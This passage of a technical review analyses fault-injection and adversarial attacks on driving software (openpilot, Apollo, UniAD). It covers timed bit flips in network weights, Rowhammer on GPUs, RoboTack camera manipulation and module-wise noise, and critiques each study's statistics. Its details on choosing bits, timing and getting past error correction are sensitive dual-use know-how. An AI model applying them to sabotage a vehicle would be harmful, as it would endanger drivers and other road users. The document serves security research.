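| Taylor top 20 | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 12.76 s |
| STAFI | Random | 31% | 68% | 80.5% | 6.50 s |
| Whole network | By context | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 6.40 s |
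| Taylor top 50 | By context | 0% | 1% | 0% | 10.71 s |
| Taylor top 20 | By context | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 6.64 s |
| STAFI | By context | 42.25% | 76% | 85.5% | 3.64 s |

The choice of bits had a much larger effect than the choice of moment. With faults injected at random times, STAFI's bits raised H1 to 31% and H2 to 68%, while bits from the Taylor top 50 caused no more hazards than occurred in the golden runs. Choosing the moment as well as using STAFI's bits added another 11.25 percentage points to H1 and 8 to H2.

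Timing had less effect on accidents, which rose by only 5 points. Even if the 400 runs in each group were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 5 points. The real margin is probably wider because the team ran the same faults repeatedly. If the search produced one pair of bits for each type of fault, all 400 runs tested only five pairs.

In the results of Zhao and colleagues, context timing increased hazards and accidents only for the bits STAFI selected, although they write that it did so consistently across all methods of selecting bits. With the Taylor top 20, H1 fell from 3% to 1.5%, and the other two methods showed no change in either hazard. The lack of an increase makes sense, because a fault that hardly changes the path is harmless at almost any moment.

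The team drew the random times from between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive, when the car was moving fast and the gap had already shrunk. The comparison therefore probably understates the difference between a well-timed fault and one at a random moment in everyday driving.

Still, timing should matter less here than it did for the one-frame faults in Apollo, because a damaged weight stays in use until a dangerous situation arises. For example, a weight damaged at second 22 still corrupts the network's output when the vehicle ahead brakes at second 30.

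Timing benefits an attacker most clearly by leaving the driver less time to react. The mean time to a hazard fell from 6.50 to 3.64 seconds. An alert driver who needs 1.75 seconds to perceive the danger would have less than 2 seconds left to act, instead of almost 5.

### Why the simpler methods did so badly

The 1% for the Taylor top 50 is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments on openpilot, in which Schmedding and colleagues damaged the top 50 weights and found hazards in 22.7% of runs. A likely reason is that all the flips in Zhao and colleagues' baselines were in sign bits, while STAFI could also choose exponent bits, which can do far more damage.

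STAFI's advantage therefore comes partly from a better choice of weights and direction and partly from a more damaging kind of flip. The experiment can't separate the two effects. A fairer baseline would flip random exponent bits in the same 100 weights. If that caused hazards in 30% of runs, for example, much of the search's apparent benefit would disappear.

The paper's headline claim is that STAFI finds 29.56 times as many hazard-inducing faults as the strongest baseline. The number comes from adding the two hazard rates:

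(42.25 + 76) / (3 + 1) = 29.56

The 1 in the denominator is the baseline's lane hazard rate, which equals the rate without any fault. Subtracting that 1% from both sums would give 117.25 / 3, or about 39, which makes STAFI look even better. But the ratio is sensitive to small changes because its denominator is so small. With the baseline's context-timed results (1.5% and 1%), the original formula would give 47.

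The ratio also counts a run twice if the car both followed too closely and left its lane, and it compares hazards per run, not distinct faults. The difference from the golden runs is easier to interpret. When STAFI makes both choices, the sensitivity S is about 0.42 for H1 and 0.75 for H2.

### Steering faults and acceleration faults

The averages hide large differences between the five types of fault. The following results are for context-timed faults, with 80 runs for each type:

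| Intended effect | H1 | H2 | Forward collision | Side collision | Mean time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 60% | 32.5% | 43.75% | 0% | 4.68 s |
| Steer left | 33.75% | 85% | 12.5% | 85% | 2.17 s |
| Steer right | 15% | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 1.32 s |
| Accelerate and steer left | 50% | 87.5% | 41.25% | 57.5% | 6.95 s |
| Accelerate and steer right | 52.5% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 3.52 s |

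Steering faults caused hazards fastest, because a car that starts near the edge of its lane has little distance to cover, while a car going too fast still takes time to close a gap. When faults steered the car right, the mean time to a hazard was too short for an alert driver even to perceive the danger.

A fault rarely affects only the intended direction. Bits that the search chose for acceleration also took the car out of its lane in almost a third of runs, because a damaged weight can affect many of Supercombo's outputs.

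It is unclear how many accidents a human driver would have prevented. In the earlier experiments, openpilot often handed control back to the driver. Zhao and colleagues mention delayed and missing warnings but don't report how often warnings or takeovers occurred. Their 85.5% is therefore closer to an accident rate for a driver who does nothing than to a forecast for supervised driving.

### The newer openpilot

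Version 0.10.3 has a redesigned network and stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. A 16-bit number has five exponent bits, and flipping the highest one turns 0.02 into about 1,300. The same kind of flip in a 32-bit weight can produce a vastly larger number, but 1,300 is still far outside the normal range.

The team tested only acceleration faults in this version, with 20 runs on the curved road and 20 behind the slowing vehicle. Faults in STAFI's bits caused H1 in 35% of runs, H2 in 50% and a forward collision in 27.5% (11 of 40). Faults in the Taylor top 50 caused one lane hazard and no accidents, and the golden runs had no hazards. The redesign evidently did not remove the weakness. Because all the injected faults were context-timed, these runs don't show how much timing matters in the newer version.

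### What this means for accidental faults

Cosmic rays hit memory at random. Supercombo had 5,811,616 weights in the earlier openpilot experiments, so a fault in a random weight would hit one of the top 100 about once in 58,000 times.

As in LBC, the highest-scoring weights account for very little of the accidental risk. Random double flips caused hazards in 2.6% of Schmedding and colleagues' openpilot runs. At that rate, the top 100 weights would cause at most about one in 1,500 accidental hazards, even if every double flip that hit them caused a hazard.

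The exact pairs of bits that STAFI selects are even less likely to flip by chance. The network has about 186 million bits, which form about 17 million billion pairs. Zhao and colleagues give 53 billion possible double flips, citing Schmedding and colleagues, but that paper gives 5.8 billion. The smaller number counts only pairs within a single weight, a restriction that STAFI's method, as described, doesn't have. The high hazard rates STAFI finds therefore matter mainly for malicious faults.

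### Could an attacker flip the bits?

Researchers have deliberately flipped bits in several kinds of computer memory, but none of the studies discussed here did so in a production driving computer. Rowhammer is the best-known software-only technique. Working memory stores bits as electric charges, which leak away and must be refreshed regularly. Repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can disturb the neighbouring rows enough to flip some of their bits. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* notes that engineers first regarded this as a reliability problem, before security researchers used it to take over computers.

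*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first such attack on the memory of Nvidia GPUs, and its flips reduced the accuracy of neural networks by up to 80%. But it produced only about 16 flips per gigabyte, and error correction stopped it. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs with error correction turned off.

Judging by the published averages, error correction would have repaired more than 99% of those flips. In the memory the team examined, 387 of the protected 16-byte blocks had two flips, which error correction can detect but not repair. Only two blocks had three flips, which it can miss.

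The rare double flips are still a problem with error correction on. One of the GPUs had an uncorrectable error about once an hour and was then unusable until someone reset it. Lin and colleagues also gained full control of the host computer despite error correction. They found that the GPU keeps using corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds after detecting a double flip. A car at 30 metres per second covers 0.3 metres in that time, so a wrong path would barely move it off course. Losing the GPU at that speed is much more dangerous, unless a backup system can take over.

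STAFI assumes that double flips get past error correction, which is true only if both flips are in the same protected block. If they are in different blocks, the memory corrects each one separately and the network is undamaged. STAFI's search does not appear to require a shared block, so error-correcting memory might correct both flips in some of the most dangerous pairs the search found.

Error correction inside the memory chip is not enough either. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) quotes researchers at ETH Zürich who reliably flipped bits in recent DDR5 chips from SK Hynix despite this correction. Nvidia currently advises combining system-level error correction with stricter limits on what a GPU can access in the host's memory, according to a summary by the research-computing consortium OSG (2026).

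An attacker also has to flip the right bits. At the highest rate that Lin and colleagues found, about one bit in 21,000 was vulnerable. If the network were placed in memory at random, the chance that at least one of the 1,600 bits in STAFI's search fell on a vulnerable cell would be about 8%. An attacker who can influence where the weights are stored would have better odds, but would still have to track the traffic to choose when to flip them.

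There is much less evidence for vehicle-class hardware. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, Nvidia included its embedded Jetson computers in its 2025 advice to turn on error correction. Schmedding and colleagues note that Nvidia's car platform uses hardware from the Jetson AGX Orin series. But the advice is a precaution and doesn't show that anyone has flipped bits on Jetson hardware.

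*Verified DRAM Address Mapping Reverse Engineering with Threshold Sweep* (2026) comes closer, studying the smaller Jetson Orin Nano. It maps memory addresses to physical rows, a preparatory step that does not show the memory is vulnerable. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) concludes that researchers have mostly demonstrated memory disturbance on platforms other than automotive microcontrollers. The danger to a car's control unit depends on whether compromised software can access the memory in the way the attack requires. An attacker would normally have to break into the car's computer first, whereas strangers can rent time on the same GPU in a shared data centre.

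An attacker with physical access to the car can also cause faults. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) examines how electromagnetic pulses can corrupt neural networks on embedded devices. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, a stranger with a few hours alone with a car could rarely remove and reinstall a control unit unnoticed. Someone who only wants to disable the system has simpler options, such as cutting its power.

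## Timed attacks on Apollo and openpilot

An attacker who can alter a camera image or a steering command does not need to flip bits in the car's memory. Researchers have tested both kinds of manipulation on Apollo and openpilot, partly to measure how much more dangerous a fault becomes when someone chooses where and when it occurs. The software versions they tested are now several years old.

### RoboTack

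*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) tested an attack program called RoboTack on Apollo 5.0 in the LGSVL simulator. The car had two cameras and a lidar, but no radar because the simulator did not support it for Apollo. The paper assumed that the attacker could alter the images from one camera but not the steering and pedal commands.

RoboTack targets the road user closest to the car. It makes that road user seem to leave the car's lane, enter it or vanish, but only if this differs from what the road user is really doing. To time the attack, it uses a small neural network to predict how far the safety potential (the margin also used in DriveFI) would fall if the error lasted a given number of frames. The attack starts only if the predicted margin is small enough.

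The team ran 851 simulations in which RoboTack chose when to start the attack and how long it lasted. In another 851, RoboTack still chose the object and the error, but the start time and duration were random. The crash columns are empty for the last two rows because there was nothing in the lane to hit.

| What Apollo wrongly perceives | Median frames altered, chosen timing | Crashes, chosen / random timing | Emergency braking, chosen / random timing |
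|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead vanishes | 48 | 31.7% / 4.4% | 53.5% / 11.6% |
| The car ahead leaves the lane | 65 | 17.3% / 2.8% | 37.3% / 7.3% |
| A crossing pedestrian vanishes | 14 | 82.6% / 10.4% | 94.4% / 39.4% |
| A crossing pedestrian leaves the lane | 32 | 84.1% / 3.5% | 97.8% / 6.6% |
| A parked car enters the lane | 48 | – | 94.6% / 50% |
| A pedestrian at the roadside enters the lane | 24 | – | 78.5% / 48.1% |

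Overall, choosing when to attack raised the crash rate from 5.1% to 52.6% and the emergency braking rate from 27.0% to 75.2%. Jha and colleagues emphasize a larger ratio, 33 times as much emergency braking as in 131 runs where everything was random. But those runs took place in a fifth scenario with mixed traffic, so the change of scenario explains part of that ratio.

The effect of timing is clearest in the attacks that hid a pedestrian from the system. Randomly timed attacks lasted 15 to 85 frames, longer than the median of 14 for attacks at chosen moments, yet caused an eighth as many crashes. Timing mattered less when the attack made the system detect a nonexistent obstacle, because that can cause sudden braking on almost any stretch of road.

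The crash rates may be too high. The simulator halted at distances below 4 metres, so the team counted an accident whenever the safety potential, which assumes comfortable braking, fell below 4 metres. A car travelling at 45 kilometres per hour needs about 26 metres to stop at 3 metres per second squared, so it would count as having crashed with just under 30 metres left. If it braked twice as hard, it could stop in 13 metres. Apollo attempted emergency braking in every run that counted as a crash, and in some of them a real car might have stopped in time.

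### Why small errors survive the tracker

Apollo does not act on single detections but tracks each object with a Kalman filter. For an object that stays still, a simple version of this filter uses the same formula as the smoothing filter in Autoware. If each new measurement has weight a, an error of size e that lasts n frames shifts the estimated position by

e × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ]

With a weight of 0.2 on each new measurement, an error of 0.5 metres shifts the estimate by 0.1 metres if it lasts one frame, but by about 0.45 metres if it lasts ten. The shift grows because the errors all point the same way, whereas the filter's designers assume that errors fall equally often on either side of the true position and cancel out over time.

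The tracker also estimates speed, which can turn a small position error into a large error in the predicted path. Suppose a car's measured position drifts sideways by 0.1 metres per frame at 15 frames per second. The tracker would infer a sideways speed of up to 1.5 metres per second. At that speed, a prediction two seconds ahead would put the car 3 metres to the side, almost a lane's width. Jha and colleagues kept the errors they introduced within one standard deviation of the detector's usual error, so a check for outliers would have caught few of them.

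Sensor fusion gave Apollo some protection, but only where the lidar could also detect the object. The lidar detected vehicles at long range, so the camera error had to last longer to have an effect, and even then it caused fewer crashes. The lidar detected pedestrians only at shorter distances. Beyond that range, the disagreement between camera and lidar delayed Apollo's recognition of the pedestrian even without an attack.

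### Corrupted commands in openpilot

In *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022) corrupted the output of openpilot 0.8.9, changing the throttle, brake and steering commands it sent to a simulated car as the car approached a slower vehicle at 60 miles per hour. They used STPA to decide when each command would be dangerous. Their rules resemble those that STAFI later used, such as the rule that accelerating is dangerous when the time gap to the vehicle ahead is short. They counted following too closely, leaving the lane and stopping on an empty road as hazards.

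| Start of the fault | Duration | Hazards | Accidents | Hazards without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 s | 39.8% | 22.9% | 21.4% |
| Random | 2.5 s | 53.5% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| By context | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 s | 26.9% | 23.1% | 15.9% |
| By context | By context | 83.4% | 44.5% | 83.1% |

The golden runs had no hazards, so S equals the hazard rate. The percentages in every column are shares of all runs.

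Zhou and colleagues present the last row as evidence for choosing the moment to inject a fault, but the third row complicates this. When they chose the start by context and the duration at random, they found fewer hazards than with completely random faults, possibly because openpilot drifted over a lane line about once every two seconds even without a fault. With the car so often near the edge of its lane, a steering fault could be dangerous at almost any time, so its duration may have mattered more than its timing.

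For acceleration faults, both start time and duration mattered. In the plotted example, no fault that began before about 24 seconds into the drive caused a hazard, however long it lasted within the tested range. Later faults caused a hazard only if they lasted at least 1.5 seconds.

The last row also differs from the others because the team kept the corrupted commands small enough to stay within openpilot's safety limits. In a separate test with context-based timing and larger commands, 76.6% of runs had a hazard, so the smaller commands did not make the attack less effective overall. Only 4 of the 1,201 hazards with the smaller commands came with an alert, and the forward collision warning never activated.

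The team also simulated a driver who noticed unusual commands immediately and acted 2.5 seconds later. With the larger commands, this driver prevented the original hazard in 83.3% of acceleration runs, but intervening caused new hazards in 66.7% of the runs, for instance when the car stopped in the middle of the road. The driver prevented no hazards from faults that affected only the steering, because these faults took only 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to cause a hazard.

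When commands stayed inside the limits, the simulated driver prevented only one hazard in 1,440 runs. This result reflects the design of the driver model more than how people drive, because the simulated driver reacted to alerts, commands beyond set limits and speeding, but not to the view through the windscreen. Acceleration faults took about 5 seconds to cause a hazard, which would give a real driver some time to notice the car ahead getting closer. The simulation also left out automatic emergency braking.

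### Camera errors in adaptive cruise control

A later study, *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), added emergency braking and a driver who also reacted to a very short following distance. Its attacks altered the camera images that openpilot 0.8.9 used to estimate its distance from the vehicle ahead. Adaptive cruise control uses this distance to set the car's speed, so an overestimate makes the car accelerate towards the other vehicle.

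Without a driver or safety mechanisms, calculated image changes caused a collision in all 1,000 runs when the team timed them by context. The same kind of change caused collisions in 3.5% of runs when timed at random, and random image changes timed by context caused them in 0.7%. As in the 2022 study, the randomly timed attacks lasted at most 2.5 seconds, so the gap between 3.5% and 100% reflects duration as well as timing.

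The team then turned on the driver model and openpilot's limits on commands, and compared altered images with altered acceleration commands.

| What the attack altered | No emergency braking | Emergency braking shares the cruise-control camera | Emergency braking has its own camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 82.6% | 82.6% | 48.7% |
| Acceleration commands | 81.9% | 20.3% | – |
| Commands that reproduced the effect of the altered images | – | 34.5% | – |

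Without emergency braking, altering the images and altering the commands were almost equally effective. When emergency braking used the same camera as the driving system, altered images were four times as effective as altered commands because they also corrupted the braking system's input. To separate this effect from the car's motion, the team recorded the commands that the altered images produced and replayed them with the images intact (last row). The collision rate fell from 82.6% to 34.5%.

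Giving the emergency brakes their own camera reduced collisions only to 48.7%, although it should have had about the same effect, since the brakes again received correct images. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the difference. By either comparison, the corrupted input to the brakes accounts for between 34 and 48 percentage points of the collision rate. A separate camera is therefore a useful but incomplete defence. With one, the brakes activated in every run, but too late in almost half of them.

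Adding radar to the cruise control did not prevent collisions either. Openpilot took a weighted average of the radar and camera distances, which reduced the camera's error without removing it. If the radar measured 30 metres, the estimate from the altered camera image was 46 and both had equal weight, the result would be 38. The team also tried standard image filters, such as compression and smoothing, but none of the settings they tested stopped the attack while keeping normal driving safe.

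The success rates depend on how easily the simulated driver notices the altered image on the car's display. By default, the driver noticed it only if the average change exceeded 15%. At a threshold of 1%, the attack succeeded in 20.4% of runs, and at 0.5% it never succeeded. The 30 people surveyed found the changes almost imperceptible, which supports a higher threshold. However, the survey did not test how people react while driving.

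Zhou and colleagues also tried the attack on a real Lexus with openpilot, using a dummy car made of plastic pipe with a photograph of a car's rear attached. The Lexus followed the dummy safely in normal operation and hit it during the attack. Emergency braking activated, but the warning came only 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision. This confirms the effect can occur outside a simulator, but the team gives no success rate for these tests.

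### The same analysis for accidental faults

Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, had already used the rule about short time gaps to time accidental sensor faults, rather than attacks, in openpilot 0.4.2. They simulated radar interference, wrong speed and steering readings, bad weather and errors in the detected lane position. The rule applies to both faults and attacks because STPA identifies when a command would be unsafe, whether rain or an attacker causes the command.

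Rubaiyat and colleagues planned 5,640 runs with context-based timing and as many with random timing. The dangerous context never arose in about a third of the context-based runs, so only 3,678 of those faults took effect. Of these, 35.8% led to a hazard, compared with 29.0% of the randomly timed faults. The researchers conclude that context-based timing covers hazards better. But it found hazards in only 23.3% of all its planned runs, so a tester with a fixed number of runs would have found more with random timing.

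Duration again affects the comparison, because the randomly timed faults lasted until the end of the drive, while the context-timed faults stopped when the dangerous context ended. This may be why false radar distances were dangerous more often with random timing (54.2% of active faults) than with context-based timing (35.6%). A persistent fault is still present when a dangerous situation arises, so choosing when to start it helps less.

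Openpilot gave no alert before 30.5% of the hazards in the context-based runs. When it did, the driver had an average of 2.7 to 6.1 seconds to respond, depending on the scenario. Alerts were much more common than in the 2022 attacks, probably partly because accidental faults are not designed to stay within the software's limits.

### How critical is perception?

RoboTack is strong evidence that perception can be a car's most critical component, since errors from one camera defeated a system that also had lidar. The cruise-control study also supports this, because perception errors can give several safeguards false data at once, while a corrupted command still leaves the braking system with correct data about the road.

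A similar problem arises within openpilot's planner. In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper on automated lane centring, Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021) placed a manipulated patch on a simulated road. As the car approached, the network became less confident about the lane lines, and the planner relied more on a path the network had predicted separately. This path was bent in the same direction, and the car moved more than a metre sideways. The separate path didn't help because it came from the same network and image. The network's confidence dropped before the car began to deviate, so the drop could serve as a warning.

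The effects of perception errors vary too much between studies to support a general claim about how dangerous they are. None of the brief perception errors that Gan and colleagues injected into Autoware corrupted a command. In the 2018 openpilot study, 557 faults in the distance measured by the camera caused no hazards, because cruise control relied mainly on radar. In the later simulations, the same kind of error caused a collision every time. How critical a sensor is depends on how much the software relies on it, which can change from one version to the next.

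Many attacks on perception also fool a detector without changing how the car drives. In the stop-sign experiments by Wang and colleagues, five combinations of attack and detector had an average success rate of about 45% against the detector, but none made the simulated car run a stop sign. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites this result as a reason to test attacks on real hardware in a closed loop.

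Wang and colleagues may have underestimated the attacks' effect because they simulated missed detections by deleting detections at random to match the rates they had measured. A tracker cannot bridge a long run of misses at the braking distance, but random deletion rarely produces one. If a detector misses 60% of frames independently, the chance that it misses 15 in a row is only about 1 in 2,000. But Jha and colleagues found that, even without an attack, Apollo's camera detector sometimes lost or badly misplaced a vehicle for dozens of consecutive frames.

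Duration and timing explain most of the differences between these results. A perception error is dangerous if it lasts long enough to change an object's tracked position or speed and the car has to react to that object during this time. For RoboTack, this typically took about 1 to 2 seconds with pedestrians and 3 to 4 seconds with vehicles. The brief errors in Autoware probably did not last long enough, and most of the stop-sign attacks worked best at distances where the car did not yet need to brake. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of driving models that combine vision and language, counts a closed-loop attack as successful only if the car's extra deviation from the attack-free run averages above a threshold over several consecutive steps.

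For brief accidental faults, planning and control are therefore more critical, because their errors pass through fewer filters. The steering command is especially sensitive because a wrong value can take the car out of its lane before a driver reacts. Perception becomes at least as critical when an error persists and the emergency brakes depend on the same camera. An attacker can choose when such an error starts and how long it lasts. Dirt on a lens can also cause a persistent error, and then only the traffic determines when it becomes dangerous.

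## Module-by-module attacks on end-to-end models such as UniAD

Perception is fairly easy to compare with planning and control when they are separate programs. In an end-to-end model, it is less obvious what a faulty component would be. Much of the research on this question uses UniAD, whose stages are still recognizable. Researchers add small calculated changes or noise to the numbers passed between stages and measure how far the planned path moves.

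### Learned features in place of messages

UniAD first combines the camera images into a grid of features that represents the scene from above. According to *VLP* (2024), five modules build on this grid to track other road users, map the road, predict motion, predict which areas will be occupied, and plan the car's path. Queries connect the modules, according to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024). A query is a list of numbers that stands for something in the scene, such as a tracked car, and the numbers get their meaning from training.

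This makes errors hard to recognize. If a bit flip changes a distance from 40 metres to 80 in a modular stack, an engineer can see the wrong value in a log, and a program can compare it with the previous frame. If one number in a UniAD query changes from 0.3 to 0.9, nobody can tell whether the car ahead now seems closer, faster or wider. An engineer can decode the query into a box or a predicted path, but the next module reads the query itself, which may contain information that the decoded output lacks.

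VAD, a related network, has no occupancy module. It represents the scene in vectorized form, so a lane boundary is a series of points instead of a region in a grid. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that VAD also adds explicit planning constraints. VAD's outputs are easier to read than a grid, but its stages still exchange learned features.

A "component" of such a network could be a block of weights, the features at one interface, or a task with its own accuracy score, such as tracking. The choice of definition can change which component appears critical. Training tunes every stage of UniAD to support planning, as Guan and colleagues note, so damaged features can spoil the plan while hardly changing the tracking score.

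### Noise at five points in UniAD

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, added noise to the camera images and to four sets of features: the tracked road users, the map, the predicted motion of other road users, and the car's own intended motion. They left out the occupancy map because UniAD uses it only in a final adjustment that steers the plan away from collisions. Their method needs gradients, which they could not compute through that adjustment.

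The method starts with small random noise at all five points. It runs the network, adds up the losses of all five modules, and computes whether raising or lowering each number in the noise would increase the total. It then shifts each number a small step in that direction, cuts back any that exceed a fixed limit, and repeats this ten times. A penalty keeps the noise small.

For comparison, the team also tried two attacks that Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2021) designed for simpler driving networks. These attacks change only the images. All the tests used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives from Boston and Singapore.

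| Noise | Tracking score (higher is better) | Planning error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.367 | 1.09 m | 0.32% |
| Same noise on every image | 0.231 | 1.31 m | 0.45% |
| Noise calculated for each image | 0.008 | 2.90 m | 2.27% |
| Noise at all five points | 0.000 | 5.37 m | 4.33% |

The planning error is the average distance between the planned positions and those of the human driver over the next three seconds. A plan that runs 3 metres too far ahead on an empty road has the same error as one that is 3 metres too far to the left. Because these are open-loop tests, the collision rate only measures how often a planned path would have hit something in the recording.

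Noise calculated for each image already destroyed tracking almost completely, so the five-point attack can't have done its extra damage by making tracking worse. Much of the extra damage probably came from noise that entered after tracking. But the five-point attack could also change many more numbers, so we would expect it to be stronger anyway. Because the team injected all the noise together, we can't tell from the results which interface is most sensitive.

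An attacker would need access to the driving computer's memory to change these features, and with that access could overwrite the planned path directly. The experiment is therefore more useful for testing the network's sensitivity than for predicting real attacks.

### What RobustE2E adds

Several of the same researchers contributed to a larger benchmark. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RobustE2E*, tested UniAD and a simpler model, ST-P3, with six attacks and 17 kinds of natural corruption, such as fog and motion blur. Some of the results for UniAD were:

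| Disturbance | Tracking score | Planning error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.576 | 1.08 m | 0% |
| Blur | 0.093 | 1.30 m | 0.77% |
| Bad weather | 0.130 | 1.32 m | 0.79% |
| Image noise calculated in one step | 0.116 | 2.05 m | 0% |
| Image noise refined over five steps | 0.061 | 2.41 m | 1.98% |
| Noise at all points | 0.048 | 2.68 m | 1.52% |

The undisturbed tracking score is much higher than the 0.367 in the earlier study, although both papers report using the same model and the same part of nuScenes. Neither paper explains the difference, so it is safer to compare scores within each table than across the two.

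Jiang and colleagues conclude that tracking is the most fragile task, with an average loss of 74%, and mapping the most robust, with a loss of 5.32%. However, the mapping figure is in percentage points. The lane score fell from 23.93% to 18.61%, a relative loss of 22%. Mapping still held up better than tracking, but the gap is smaller than the published numbers suggest.

A low tracking score is also a weak predictor of planning error. Blur harmed tracking more than one-step image noise did, but it increased the planning error by only 20%, while the noise increased it by 89%. This is probably because blur removes detail without pushing the plan in any particular direction, whereas the noise is calculated to increase errors across the whole network. Ranking modules by how much their own scores fall is therefore a poor way to identify which faults endanger the car.

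ST-P3's planning error rose by about 82% on average, compared with 58% for UniAD. Jiang and colleagues attribute UniAD's advantage to its larger number of tasks, which can compensate for each other's errors. This is possible, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

### Which interface is the most sensitive?

Jiang and colleagues also injected noise into UniAD one point at a time. They calculated some of the noise to harm the task closest to the injection point, and some to harm the plan. Noise aimed at the plan increased the error in predicted motion by only 0.19 metres on average, compared with 2.32 metres for noise aimed at the closest task, but it damaged the plan more. A monitor that checked only the motion predictions could therefore miss the more dangerous errors.

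Noise between tracking and motion prediction harmed planning more than noise in the images or the map features did. The team concludes that perception is the most critical target. But in the one scene they illustrate, noise between motion prediction and planning moved the planned path the most.

The ranking also depends on how much noise the team allowed at each point. They limited the change to each number to 0.2 everywhere, because they knew of no guideline for features, but this allows more total noise at points with more numbers. A nuScenes image has 1.44 million pixels, so changing each by 0.2 gives a total change (the square root of the sum of squares) of 0.2 × √1,440,000 = 240. For a query of 256 numbers, the limit allows only 0.2 × √256 = 3.2.

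*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists a noise limit of 0.8 for UniAD's tracking module and 0.1 for the other four. Another table in the paper shows that the 0.8 limit applies to the camera images, which are the tracking module's input. The limit for noise in the features passed from tracking to motion prediction was 0.1, the same as for the other features.

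One way to make the comparison fairer is to change the features at each interface by the same percentage. In an invented example, typical values are about 0.5 in the tracking features and about 5 in the map features, so noise of 0.1 changes the first by 20% and the second by 2%. If the planning error rises by 0.4 metres with noise in tracking and by 0.1 metres with noise in the map, tracking looks four times as sensitive. But the error rises by 0.02 metres per 1% change in tracking and 0.05 metres per 1% change in the map, so the map is more sensitive. This assumes that the increase in error is proportional to the noise, which a researcher could check by testing several noise levels.

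Another option is to compare equal physical errors. A researcher could increase the noise until the decoded position of the car ahead is wrong by half a metre, do the same for a lane boundary, and see which error changes the plan more. The results would be easier to relate to driving. But this method would miss noise that changes the plan without changing the decoded outputs much, as some of the noise in RobustE2E seems to have done.

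Either comparison would provide little information about hardware faults. None of the UniAD and VAD experiments described here injected such faults. Calculated noise makes thousands of small, coordinated changes, whereas a bit flip changes one number, possibly by a huge amount. An interface's sensitivity to coordinated noise therefore may not predict how well it masks a single wrong number.

### Training with noise in every module

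Zhang and colleagues used noise at the interfaces to make the networks more robust. For each batch of training data, their method calculates noise that raises the total loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss with the noise present. It also gives slightly more influence to modules whose losses are falling slowly. For UniAD, they trained an already trained network for three more passes through the data, each taking a day on eight data-centre GPUs.

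The table below gives the average planning error in metres. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Test | UniAD before | UniAD after | VAD before | VAD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.08 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Image noise refined over five steps | 2.43 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

For VAD, the training increased the error on clean images by 0.35 metres, or 48%, and reduced it under AutoAttack by only 0.11. If every metre of error is equally bad, the training helps overall only when the car is under attack more than about 76% of the time (0.35 / 0.46). For UniAD, the error rose by 0.20 metres on clean images and fell by 0.77 under attack, so the break-even point is about 21%. Real attacks are presumably far rarer than either figure, so the training would do more harm than good unless the attacks it prevents are much more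 dangerous than the average error suggests.

VAD's planning error of 1.08 metres on clean images after training may be a mistake, though. The error was lower under attack, at 0.89 metres with the five-step attack and as low as 0.72 with noise calculated on UniAD, and an attack should not improve the plan. UniAD's error before training was also 1.08. The paper's text also gives an improvement of 0.58 metres for VAD, which its table doesn't support.

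Zhang and colleagues also repeated the training without noise at one interface or with noise at only one. From 20 repetitions of each setting, they concluded that the interface between tracking and motion prediction was the most fragile. But in a separate table of errors under attack, leaving out the noise at two other places raised the error slightly more. The error was 1.72 metres when the training included all the noise. It rose to 2.17 without noise on the images, 2.13 without noise between motion prediction and planning, 2.11 without noise between tracking and motion prediction, 1.98 without noise on the map features, and 1.93 without noise on the occupancy module's input.

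These experiments measure how much training with noise at a given point improves the network, which is not quite the same as how dangerous a fault there would be. There is fairly consistent evidence that tracking features matter more than map features, but only weak evidence that they matter more than the planner's direct input, especially since both studies come from overlapping teams and use the same model and dataset.

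### Results change in closed-loop tests

Zhang and colleagues then connected both networks to CARLA and added one fixed noise pattern to the camera images. VAD's driving score fell 32%, from 37.72 to 25.64, while UniAD's fell only 4%, from 39.42 to 37.91. VAD had seemed more resilient in the open-loop tests, where the five-step image attack raised its planning error by 27%, compared with 125% for UniAD.

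The attacks in the two settings differed, which may explain part of the reversal. UniAD's pass rate was also already low in some situations, which limited how far noise could reduce it. In the emergency braking tests, it fell from 14.54% without noise to 7.27% with noise. Zhang and colleagues connected the models through Bench2Drive, whose default controller can overwrite a model's steering, and this may have masked some of the errors.

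The paper reports two different scores for VAD under attack after training, so it is unclear how much the training helped in these drives. The table gives 35.39, which would mean VAD recovered most of the loss, but the text gives 26.87, which would mean it recovered almost none.

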